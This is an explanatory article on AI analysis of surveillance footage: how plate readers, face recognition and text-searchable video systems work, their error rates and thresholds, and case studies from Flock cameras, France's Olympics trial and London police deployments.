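# AI Analysis of Cameras, Drones and Wireless Sensors for Tracking People

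## What changes when machines watch the cameras

AI surveillance of public places uses software to find people and vehicles in data from cameras, drones and wireless sensors, and then to recognise them, follow them or infer what they are doing. Police forces are its most visible users, but border agencies, councils and shops buy it too. Much of the hardware is older than the software. Street cameras have filmed passers-by for decades, and plate readers have similarly recorded vehicle license plates, along with the time and place of each reading. The software can go through all that material without a person watching it.

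### The old limit was attention

Stanley (2019) wrote in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, that video had become cheap to gather but was still expensive to watch before machines could analyze it. Nobody looks at most stored footage, because most of it shows nothing of interest. The footage also has many different owners, so anyone who wanted to follow one person from camera to camera had to collect the recordings and watch them. As a result, Stanley wrote, people's movements were recorded but "practically obscure", a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court case.

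Live watching worked even less well. A 1999 guide to school security from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs described experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, some 20 years earlier, in which people watched monitors for hours, looking for particular events. After 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen well below an acceptable level. Stanley repeats the 20-minute figure. The tests are now nearly half a century old, so the exact number of minutes deserves little weight, but the guide's practical advice is still good. It recommended recording everything and looking afterwards, with live viewing only where something else had already directed the guard's attention, such as a buzzer at a locked door or a run of break-ins at the same hour each day.

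A rough calculation shows how far any city was from watching all its cameras. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities*, a count by a technology research site, lists 80,303 mainly public cameras in New York. If one operator can follow ten screens, which is generous, the city needs about 8,030 people watching at any moment. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them, so each post needs nearly five people, or about 39,000 in all. Allowing 20 minutes' rest after every 20 minutes of watching doubles the figure to 78,000. London, with over 130,000 cameras in the same count, would need some 63,000 people before any rest. Actual staffing was far lower. Newark, New Jersey, installed a camera system in five phases between 2007 and 2010, and two operators per shift watched the live footage, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of an evaluation by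 the criminologist Eric Piza.

Stanley argued that software would make analysis as cheap as collection, and that this would be a change in kind, like water reaching its freezing point. That was mostly a forecast in 2019, but a good part of it had happened by 2026. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, cites a manager at the Chinese camera maker Hikvision who said that police no longer need to review footage by hand because they can type a description and the system returns the clips. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a European official who appeared in the same newspaper's reporting: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". The manager's company sells the technology and the official is an enthusiastic customer, and neither gave an error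 rate.

*The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025) includes a more modest account from Helen Kimber, a data scientist at the security company Genetec, in which the software makes a "first pass" over the video and a person decides what to do about the results. On that description, operators still have limited attention, but they now give it to alerts and search results instead of hours of footage of empty corridors. Review that takes less staff time may also change what the public expects of the police. Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Walker that "all the risk is in not looking" and that he could imagine officers having to explain after a crime why they had not used the software.

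### Four different tasks

"Watching" covers four jobs, and a system can be good at one and poor at the next.

Detecting means establishing that someone is there. The 1999 school guide already separated this from identifying. For an alarm in an off-limits area, a black-and-white picture is enough, because the guard only needs to know that someone has got in. Identifying, the step that face recognition automates, means putting a name to the person, and it takes far more detail. In the guide's example, a school principal could look among the students for a boy with red hair and a dark yellow jacket who had driven off in a light blue car.

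Linking joins sightings over time. If software establishes that the person at the station entrance later stood on platform 4, it has traced their route, and it can do this without identifying them. Linking sightings across cameras is usually called re-identification. In 2019 Stanley still listed it among the hard problems, because lighting, posture, cluttered backgrounds and people walking in front of one another all caused the software to make errors. Cars are much easier to link because each has a unique license plate designed to be read.

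Some systems also try to infer behaviour. By 2019, vendors were already selling products that they said could detect loiterers, people walking the wrong way and abandoned bags. The Chinese systems that The Decoder describes are meant to raise alerts for erratic driving, gathering crowds and suicidal behaviour on bridges. This is the least reliable of the four tasks, because the software can measure only positions and movements and has to infer what they mean. A man who has stood on a corner for ten minutes may be loitering or waiting for a lift. Kimber told Walker that Genetec blocks searches for words such as "suspicious" in its own product because the results would reveal little except the algorithm's bias.

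### Alerts, searches and records of everyone

The same camera can support both live alerts and later searches of stored records. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police have told it to look for, and sends an alert when one of them seems to walk past. A later search might, for example, compare a photograph or video still with a stored database of faces. Such searches can concern anyone for whom records exist, whereas live alerts are limited to people already on the watchlist.

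Britain's plate readers both flag vehicles as they pass and keep records for later investigations. *National ANPR Service* (2025), the data protection assessment for the automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) system that British police forces share, describes the process. A camera reads each passing vehicle's plate, and the system immediately checks it against a list of vehicles of interest. If it matches, officers receive an alert and may stop the car. The system also keeps a record of every other vehicle, with the time, place and pictures, for a year in case an investigator needs it. At over 100 million readings a day, that comes to more than 36 billion records, nearly all of them about drivers whom nobody suspected of anything at the time.

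Tracking someone for a reason established beforehand is different from recording everyone in case it is useful later. Sampson, who is also a non-executive director of FaceWatch, which sells facial recognition to shops, compares live facial recognition to spearfishing and says the cameras do not see people who are off the watchlist. But the software has to measure every face to check it against the list, and bystanders are protected by prompt deletion of those measurements. He calls "backstage" searches of existing photos and videos "much more widespread and probably much more intrusive" than live recognition.

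How far back a search can reach depends on the retention period, the time an operator keeps a record before deleting it. Flock Safety, which supplies most American plate readers, normally keeps readings for 30 days and plans to cut that to seven days from January 2027, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). Readings still accumulate quickly. SlashGear also cites a lawsuit which revealed that, in four months, the cameras had logged one Virginia resident 526 times and another 849 times, or about seven times a day.

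### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Face recognition software uses a neural network, a program that gets its settings from training on many examples, to turn each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list usually contains several hundred numbers, and similar faces get similar lists. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person produce lists that are close together, while photographs of different people produce lists that are further apart. The software compares these lists instead of the pixels because a change of light or angle alters nearly all the pixels. The same method works for bodies, vehicles and whole scenes, and newer tools that search video by description are based on it.

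Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the watchlist photograph of a wanted man has the embedding a = (2, 1, 2), and a video still of a passer-by has b = (1, 2, 2). A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds them up: 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each list has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the score is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A score of 1 would mean the lists point in the same direction. A stranger with the embedding (2, −2, 1) scores 4/9 against the photograph, or about 0.44.

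Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Suppose the passer-by really is the wanted man. The system finds him with a threshold of 0.85 but misses him with one of 0.90, which is a false negative. If a lookalike scores 0.87, the system reports him too at the 0.85 threshold, which is a false positive, a match with the wrong person. A threshold of 0.88 would give the right result for both men, but nobody can know that beforehand, and the next two faces will score differently.

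Over a crowd the trade-off looks like this. The numbers are invented: 20 sought people pass the camera, along with 10,000 others.

| Threshold | Sought people found | False negatives | False positives | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19 | 1 | 50 | 28% |
| 0.85 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 92% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires a better network or better pictures. In the top row, only one innocent passer-by in 200 sets off an alert, yet nearly three in four alerts are wrong because the sought people are so rare in the crowd. Searches of larger databases likewise return more false matches. Even at the bottom row's rate of one false positive per 10,000 people, searching a database of ten million faces would return about a thousand wrong candidates.

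Any accuracy claim therefore needs to include both error rates, the threshold and the number of people compared. Arrest totals can't replace these figures. According to Walker, London's Metropolitan Police said in July 2025 that live facial recognition had led to more than 1,000 arrests since January 2024, but that total doesn't show how many people the system wrongly matched or how many it missed.

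Plate readers also make mistakes, though simpler ones. *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport*, a warning about risks to the British system, estimated that up to 2.4 million plates a day would be misread even if the cameras were 97 percent accurate. At today's volume, the same error rate would produce about three million. Most of these misreadings do no harm at the roadside. A misreading causes a false positive only if the wrong characters match a plate on the list, and a false negative only if the car was on the list. The letter focused on the risk that innocent motorists would receive penalty notices.

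### How many cameras there are

The British police know fairly well how many plate readers they have, because the cameras all feed one national system. The March 2026 update of *National ANPR Service* lists 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras. Statewatch's *UK Home Office data protection review of the largest vehicle surveillance system* quotes an earlier edition, which listed around 12,700 cameras and 60 million readings a day. The number of cameras has grown little, if at all, since then, but daily readings have risen by two thirds.

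Estimates of the number of ordinary cameras in Britain vary widely. ITPro's *How many CCTV cameras are out there?* quoted two officials at one London event whose estimates ranged from 30,000 to four million. In 2011 Cheshire police had community support officers physically count almost every camera in the county, and extrapolated to 1.85 million for the country (Security Magazine, 2011). The figure in circulation now is 21 million, a 2021 estimate by the British Security Industry Association. Some of that increase must be real and some must come from different counting methods, but it is hard to say how much comes from each.

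Counts of public cameras also need care. Comparitech's *Watching You, Funded by You*, which used freedom-of-information requests, found around 130,000 cameras at the 35 police forces that answered. But that total includes 31,077 from the Metropolitan Police, of which 26,500 are worn on officers' uniforms. Comparitech's two studies also give different figures for the London borough of Hackney, 13.2 and 9.1 cameras per thousand residents.

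A 2014 industry study cited by Stanley implied that the United States had around 40 million surveillance cameras of all kinds. Plate readers have been counted more closely, but the count is disputed. Flock said in the summer of 2026 that it ran more than 120,000 cameras. Mazurov (2026), in *Flock Wants The Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*, then reported on a map showing over 170,000, which the security researcher Joshua Michael had built from Flock's own device records. Mazurov visited six of the mapped places in Arizona and found a camera at each.

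DeFlock The USA, a campaign group opposed to the cameras, went through the same records and found the company's number roughly right (*Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right*, 2026). The higher totals include devices that Flock had only planned or had already taken down. Without them, 123,638 plate-reading cameras were in service. This recount is more convincing than the higher totals, particularly because it goes against the group's interest. However, the records date from December 2025, months before Flock's statement, and the count leaves out 13,231 Condor devices, which are video cameras. Across all manufacturers, the group's volunteers had logged 142,848 active plate readers by late September 2026. That is probably the best available figure for the country, though the volunteers will have missed some cameras and some of those they logged have since come down.

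The usual figure for China, 700 million cameras, is weak. It goes back to a market research estimate for 2021. Comparitech divides it by the population and applies the resulting ratio to every city, which is how it arrives at exactly 15,065,778 cameras for Shanghai. The claim that China has more cameras than any other country is much better supported. Security World Market's *Novaira surveillance industry faces unprecedented price increases* attributes it to a market research firm, which also found that Chinese sales of video surveillance equipment fell in 2025 for the fourth year running. A camera total is a poor measure of how much footage software examines. The Decoder reports, for example, that some Chinese agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the computers behind them.

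## How cameras turn street scenes into searchable records

Flock's plate readers are solar-powered cameras on poles, each with a small computer inside. They are a good example of how a picture of a street becomes a database entry, because the company has described the process in some detail and outsiders have examined one of the cameras. Fortune (2026) reported that Flock's cameras log every passing vehicle in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states. Other makers' systems follow much the same steps, though they may divide the work differently between the camera and the server.

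### From a passing car to a stored record

The camera starts taking pictures less than a tenth of a second after it detects a moving vehicle, according to a brochure from Flock Safety (2025), and it can take several frames of a car travelling at up to 75 miles per hour. At that speed the car covers about 3.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the exposure has to be very short to keep the plate from blurring.

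Each frame then goes through an object detector, a neural network trained on pictures in which people have drawn labelled boxes around the things of interest. Given a new picture, it draws its own boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" or "bicycle" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below a confidence cutoff, and where several boxes cover the same car, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. This leaves a short list, for example a vehicle at 0.96 and, inside its box, a license plate at 0.91. The cutoff involves the same trade-off as the threshold in face recognition.

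A detector handles every frame separately, so something else has to establish that the car in one frame is also the car in the next. That is tracking. The simplest method compares the boxes, using a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

If a car's box is 100 pixels square and moves 20 pixels to the right in the next frame, the two boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. A car two lanes away shares no pixels with the first box and scores 0. The tracker joins the boxes that overlap most and gives them a temporary number. A fast car can move so far between frames that its boxes don't overlap, so trackers usually predict each box's next position from its recent speed and direction and compare the new boxes with that prediction. If a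 truck blocks the view for too long, the car gets a new number when it reappears.

Some cameras also move to keep their subject in view. According to the technology news site 404 Media, Flock's Condor is a pan-tilt-zoom camera designed to record and track people, and operators can set it to zoom in on faces automatically. This kind of tracking ends when the person leaves the camera's view, and finding them on another camera takes different methods.

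Tracking gives a plate reader several pictures of the same plate. The software cuts out the plate, straightens it and passes it to a network that outputs the characters, with a confidence for each. If two frames give 7KD482 and a third gives 7KO482, the system can go with the majority. Voting doesn't help when every frame has the same fault, such as mud on a digit or a typeface in which zero and the letter O look alike. Small errors also add up over a whole plate. A reader that gets each character right 99.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, reads a seven-character plate correctly 0.995⁷ = 96.6 percent of the time, so it misreads about one plate in 29.

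Other networks label the vehicle itself from lists of body types, makes and colours. Flock Safety's customer brochure also lists decals, bumper stickers and accessories, and a description of the cameras reposted by beSpacific adds damage, aftermarket wheels and direction of travel. In a 2024 presentation quoted in Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, the company called the combination a "Vehicle Fingerprint" and promoted it for cases where the police lack a full plate number. The name is a little overstated, because thousands of white vans share a make, colour and body type, and narrowing the search depends on details such as a dent or sticker.

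According to Flock's brochure, the camera sends its pictures to the cloud, meaning rented servers, where software reads the plate's characters and labels the vehicle. The company can therefore improve its plate reading without modifying the cameras, but every passing car's picture leaves the roadside, whether or not anyone is looking for the car. Some other systems read the plate in the camera itself and can send only the text.

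Each license plate reader record is small. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) lists pictures of the plate and vehicle, the vehicle's characteristics, the plate number and state, the date and time, and the camera's location. Customers can choose a retention period other than Flock's default, and they can keep records longer for an investigation.

Each record from a Flock license plate reader contains a plate, a place and a time, so anyone who sorts one plate's records by time has a partial history of that car's movements. For the Virginia driver whom the cameras logged 849 times in four months, that history would be fairly full. Flock Safety's *Why Are Some Flock Cameras Being Removed by Cities?* (2026) says that the readers take "point-in-time images" and cannot track people or vehicles over time, which is accurate for a single reading but not for a series of them.

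### What one camera contained

Until September 2026, most public knowledge of the software on these cameras came from Flock. Then a group of hackers took a Flock camera from above a road, copied most of its data and gave the files to journalists. 404 Media and WIRED analysed the files together, and *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported the results. According to the summary in *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026), the camera had a processor like those in mid-range smartphones and ran about 20 apps that Flock had built.

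The camera's detector looks for people as well as vehicles, license plates and bicycles. When it finds a person, it records their position in the image and a confidence level for the detection, according to article passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026). The software also sometimes picked out bumper stickers and other graphics, and in one case an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. So the camera isolates at least some details itself, before the servers receive anything. Cox wrote that the servers "presumably" read the plates, and Flock's brochure supports this.

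The logs covered about 21 days, spread over several periods. The camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated about 1.6 million images, or some 32 for each vehicle. It logged around 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on the busiest. (Dividing the total by 21 gives only about 2,400 a day, probably because some of the periods began or ended partway through a day.) The image count is high mostly because the camera takes many frames of each car so that at least one is legible. The number of vehicles is therefore a better guide to how much the camera recorded about the public.

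The software in Flock Safety's plate readers looks for people and logs them when it finds them. The company's *How Flock Protects and Manages Data* is therefore wrong, if taken literally, when it says of the readers, "It captures vehicles. Not people." The same page says that the readers do not collect biometric data, driver information or facial recognition data. Nothing in the published analysis contradicts this, because software can detect a person without recognising a face.

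It is less clear what Flock uses these detections for. A detector trained on ordinary street scenes will usually have a category for people, and the company may run the same software on several products or use the category to discard pictures triggered by pedestrians. It may also use the detections for alerts. Another of Flock Safety's brochures for plate readers shows a sample alert reading "PERSON DETECTED" for activity in a parking lot after hours, but does not make clear whether a plate reader or a separate video camera would raise it. A footnote in *FlockOne*, a Flock Safety product page, says that customers can search for people only on video, and the analysis of the camera did not show otherwise.

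The two accounts also differ in emphasis on how much data stays on the camera. Flock Safety says in a factsheet for local governments that the camera holds data for a short time and removes it automatically after uploading it. The journalists had videos of thousands of vehicle detections. At 3,300 vehicles a day, a few thousand might be little more than a day's traffic, so the company's description could still be right. A week after the article appeared, the company's security chief wrote in a post, *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), that people who stole older cameras could reach only a limited number of images and never got into the cloud system. He referred specifically to older models and did not discuss the detection of people. A single camera is also weak evidence about what more than 120,000 cameras are running.

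It has also been unclear whether the readers are video cameras. In June 2025 Flock wrote that all its existing plate readers would soon be able to stream live video after an optional software update, with no new hardware. Its chief executive later said that they don't do video, 404 Media reported, and Flock now tells the public that customers cannot view a live feed from a plate reader. That may well describe the current product, but the 2025 announcement shows that this is a software choice the company could reverse remotely.

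### Misread plates

Flock's policy document claims high accuracy but gives no figure. It says that the system holds back low-confidence plate readings, that some readings will still be incomplete or wrong, and that users should check the plate themselves before acting on an alert or search result.

Even accurate plate readers make many mistakes when they scan millions of plates. Oakland, California, has 293 readers, which made over 638 million readings in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. That is nearly 6,000 per reader per day. If one in a thousand were wrong, the city would have collected about 638,000 misreadings that year. Nearly all of them would go unnoticed, since few would match a wanted vehicle.

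As in face recognition, the error rate is usually much higher among alerts than among all readings. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them wanted, and the system misreads 1 percent of plates, or 10,000. If one in 200 of those misreadings matches a number on the list, officers receive 50 false alerts along with about 100 correct ones. A third of all alerts are then wrong, even though 99 percent of the readings are right. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic. In a randomized trial in Vallejo, California, which the police officer Jason Potts described in 2018, more than a third of the alerts from fixed readers were misreadings. That equipment is now old, and newer readers are probably better. A city that wants to know how well its own system performs should ask what share of its alerts turn out to be wrong, since a vendor's figure for reading accuracy doesn't measure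 this.

In 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 in Denise Green's plate as a 7. The misread number belonged to a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The photograph was too blurred to read, and the officer who stopped her had not checked the plate by eye. Police pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her before anyone found the mistake. The federal appeals court described these facts in its 2014 opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*. Comparing either the plate or the vehicle with the alert would have prevented the stop.

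Errors can also repeat. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes Colorado drivers whom police stopped after Flock's license plate readers confused a zero with the letter O. One of them told the local station 9News that officers received an alert every time a camera saw his car, and police said they could not take him off the list. Extra frames do not fix this kind of error, and it can recur each time the driver passes another camera on the network.

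Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. In September 2025 a police sergeant in Colorado went to Chrisanna Elser's door with a summons for stealing a package, and told her that nobody could get a breath of fresh air in the town without the police knowing. Footage from her truck's own cameras showed that she had driven through the area without stopping. The charges were eventually dropped, Engadget reports. The reading seems to have been correct, but the police treated evidence that a vehicle had passed through a place as evidence of what the driver had done there.

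### Searching by description

Attribute labels only help if somebody thought of them beforehand. A system with categories for colour and body type can find red pickups, but not a pickup with a dirt bike in the back unless its makers trained it on dirt bikes. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, explains that vision-language models remove this restriction because they learn from images together with ordinary text. Such a model might pick out a zebra without having been trained on pictures of zebras, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

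The standard method uses two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length, so a program can compare the two directly. The best-known early example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each round of training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts the networks so that each picture scores higher with its own caption and lower with the others. A batch of 1,000 gives 1,000 right pairs and 999,000 wrong ones. The wrong pairs help the networks learn details such as colour, which they need to tell the caption "man in a red jacket" from "man in a blue jacket".

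For a query q and a frame f, with t(q) the text embedding and v(f) the image embedding, the score is the same cosine that face recognition uses:

score(q, f) = (t(q) · v(f)) / (|t(q)| × |v(f)|)

The system can compute the embedding v(f) once, when the footage comes in, and store it. When an officer types a query, the system only has to embed the words, multiply and sort. The search therefore takes seconds, and officers can search old footage for things that nobody had in mind when it was recorded.

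Suppose again that each embedding has three numbers, and that the query "white van with a ladder on the roof" has the embedding (2, 3, 6), which has length 7. The system has stored three frames, whose embeddings also have length 7.

| Frame | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White van with a ladder | (3, 2, 6) | (6 + 6 + 36) / 49 | 0.98 |
| White van with an empty roof | (6, 3, 2) | (12 + 9 + 12) / 49 | 0.67 |
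| Blue hatchback | (6, −2, 3) | (12 − 6 + 18) / 49 | 0.49 |

The van with the ladder correctly ranks first. If it had never driven past, the other two scores would be the same, and the van with the empty roof would rank first. Sorting always puts something at the top, so a person who sees only the ordered pictures cannot tell from the order whether the first one is an excellent match or just the best of several poor ones.

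A threshold would let the system report "nothing found", but it is hard to choose one that works for every query. In models like CLIP, even a good match between a picture and a sentence often scores only around 0.3, not far above a poor match, and typical scores vary with the wording. Choosing a threshold is easier in face recognition, which always compares faces with faces. Alerts based on a description still need a threshold to determine when the software notifies someone.

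Flock Safety's version is called FreeForm, and its page, *Flock FreeForm*, lists "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as sample queries. A search for a person covers video feeds, including those that other agencies or businesses have agreed to share. A search for a vehicle also covers plate readers. Customers can also set alerts. The page does not name the model FreeForm uses, so FreeForm may work differently from the two-network method.

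Police use it to look for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of such searches, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Some mentioned race or signs of a person's political affiliation, which shows the drawback of a search box that accepts any words. With fixed menus, the vendor had to decide which categories to offer. Genetec's block on the word "suspicious", mentioned earlier, is an attempt to restore some of that restriction.

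Published tests of these searches mostly measure how often the right person comes first in the results. Jiang and Ye (2023), in *Cross-Modal Implicit Relation Reasoning and Aligning for Text-to-Image Person Retrieval*, adapted CLIP to find pedestrians from written descriptions. On the most widely used test set, which has pictures of 1,000 people, the top result was the right person in 73 percent of searches. On a set of images from 15 cameras, with only 200 people to choose from, it was 60 percent. Models have improved a lot since then and would probably do better on the same pictures. However, the tests are easier than police work because a city contains far more than 1,000 people, many of them dressed alike. The person described is also always in the test collection, so the tests do not measure how the system behaves when that person is absent.

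Commercial products get less scrutiny. Stanley cites a test by IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, in which some of a new product's results were "incredibly impressive" and others were "incredibly bad". He also quotes researchers who found that most vision-language models struggle with counting and spatial relationships and often ignore part of a prompt. Ignoring part of a prompt is probably the most serious of these faults in a police search. If the model gives little weight to the cowboy hat, the officer gets a page of men in blue shirts who match only part of the description.

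An operator at the Elk Grove police department, quoted on Flock's page, describes sometimes going through 6,000 results to find one car, where FreeForm could bring up three. That reduction is believable. But if the right car is among the 5,997 results the operator no longer looks at, nothing on the screen shows it, and the search just seems to have failed. Such false negatives are harder to notice than false positives, which officers tend to discover when they follow them up.

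Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Stanley estimated in March 2025 that one of Google's Gemini models could analyse video for roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, analysing every hour of footage from New York's mainly public cameras would cost about $70 million a year, without the tens of thousands of staff needed to watch it live.

### France's trial of behaviour detection

Recognising events as they happen is harder for software than finding a person by appearance, such as a man in a cowboy hat. France tried it under a law passed in May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. The law let police and transport operators run such software on cameras at large sporting, cultural and festive events and in nearby transport until 31 March 2025. It prohibited facial recognition and required an official evaluation. The software could only raise an alert, and a person had to decide how to respond.

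A decree that August listed eight events: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles moving against the normal direction of traffic, entry into a prohibited or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires. Several of these require little more than detection, tracking and a rule. To detect intrusion, an operator draws a boundary on the picture and the software raises an alert when the box around a person crosses it. To detect movement in the wrong direction, the software compares the tracked path with the permitted one. Abandoned objects are more complicated because the software has to detect a bag, establish that it has stayed still for long enough, and work out that its owner has left, and it can make a mistake at each step.

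The evaluation committee, led by Christian Vigouroux of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance was uneven and depended heavily on the site, the operator and the position of the cameras. The software was best at detecting intrusion and movement in the wrong direction, and it was well suited to the enclosed spaces of the Paris metro. Its density estimates were more variable, and it had trouble counting when too many people were in view, which is when a count is most useful. It also had difficulty with crowd movements, partly because it is hard to define beforehand how a dangerous surge differs from a crowd leaving a concert.

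The software did poorly at detecting abandoned objects. At the national railway, SNCF, it raised 270 alerts for them, of which 62 percent were false and only 21 were relevant. The remaining 80 or so were presumably real objects that did not need a response. About one alert in 13 was therefore useful to the staff who had to check them. Weapons, fires and serious falls are hard to evaluate for a different reason. They so rarely occur in front of a given camera that a trial of this length offers too few real cases to estimate how many the software would miss.

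Despite these results, the French parliament voted in spring 2025 to extend the trial to March 2027, through a clause in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the clause that April on procedural grounds, because it had too little to do with the original bill, without ruling on the technology itself. The government then proposed another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps.

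## Live facial recognition in crowds

France kept facial recognition out of its camera trial, but British police now routinely scan faces in crowds. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. The government had announced plans to buy 40 more camera vans so that every force could use the technology. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is the largest user, and it publishes how many faces it scans and how many alerts are wrong.

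### A London deployment from start to finish

Officers draw up a new watchlist for each deployment no more than 24 hours beforehand, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The list includes people wanted by the police or the courts, and offenders under court-imposed conditions. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a man who was on a watchlist in Lewisham because a court had barred him from using software that hid his browsing history. The cameras picked him out in July 2025, officers found that he was using a private browsing app, and he received a 20-month sentence.

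The software computes an embedding for each watchlist photograph beforehand. The cameras, usually on a van, cover a fixed area of pavement, and the force puts up signs nearby. When somebody walks through, the software compares the embedding of their face with every watchlist embedding and keeps the best match.

If the best match scores above the threshold, officers get an alert. The Met never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. These numbers only have meaning within one supplier's software, and 0.64 does not mean a 64 percent chance that the match is right.

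A trained officer compares the passer-by's picture with the watchlist photograph and decides whether to act. If the match looks right, officers stop the person and check who they are. This review catches some errors, but not all. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match, and he later joined a legal challenge against the force.

When a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system immediately and permanently deletes the face's biometric data. Unlike a plate reader, it builds up no history of where ordinary passers-by have been, though other cameras in the same street may still have recorded them. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) reports that police in Cambridgeshire delete the images linked to an alert immediately after use or within 24 hours. The Met deletes the watchlist after the deployment.

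### Two error rates from the same ten mistakes

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met carried out 203 deployments and scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, and officers made 962 arrests. Three divisions give the figures that people most often quote or need:

- False alerts per face scanned: 10 / 3,147,436 = 0.0003%, or one in about 315,000.
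- False alerts per alert: 10 / 2,077 = 0.48%, or one in about 208.
- Faces scanned per arrest: 3,147,436 / 962 = about 3,272.

As with plate readers, the error rate is much higher among alerts than among everyone scanned, here about 1,500 times as high, because more than three million of the faces triggered nothing. The Met's publicity uses the lower rate, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the higher one. (The figures count faces and not different people, so someone who walks past twice can count twice.)

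The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many sought people are in the crowd. By June 2026, a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The rate of false alerts per face was about as low as the Met's, but the share of alerts that were wrong was 100%, because the system had found none of the sought people.

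SE Londoner, a local news site, reported that false alerts fell from 87.5 percent of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. Better software probably explains much of the drop. Watchlists may also have included more of the people who walked past the cameras, which would lower the percentage even if the software were no more accurate.

Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, counted nine incorrect alerts and announced an error rate of 0.00065 percent. Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The alerts led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those were all the correct alerts and none overlapped, about 3 percent of alerts were wrong. This rough estimate is much more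 useful than the police figure for judging how much an officer should trust an alert.

Fewer than half of the Met's correct alerts led to an arrest. Some of the rest would have been for people who were complying with court conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. That is a fair description of the figures, but the police say the watchlist is partly intended for checking on such people.

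### Testing for the people the cameras miss

The street figures do not count false negatives. When someone police are looking for walks past without setting off an alert, the system deletes their data like everyone else's, and nobody knows they were there. The Met's 2,067 correct alerts are consistent with the software finding 90 percent of such people who passed and missing about 230, or finding half and missing another 2,067.

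To measure how often a system misses people, testers have to know who walked past. In the summer of 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets, mixed with the public during five real deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode and was asked to walk past the cameras ten times, scanning the badge each time. This gave 3,988 walks by known people. Testers can run the saved video through different face recognition systems to compare them on the same crowd.

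The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, first used the videos to test NEC's NeoFace, the software the Met uses. Its latest report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), covers a different product. To find the share of sought people that Corsight's software recognised, NPL added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist with about 180,000 police custody images. To count false alerts, it removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the video again, so any match with a volunteer had to be wrong.

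| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts in 3,988 walks | Expected false alerts with an 18,000-image watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 walks |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
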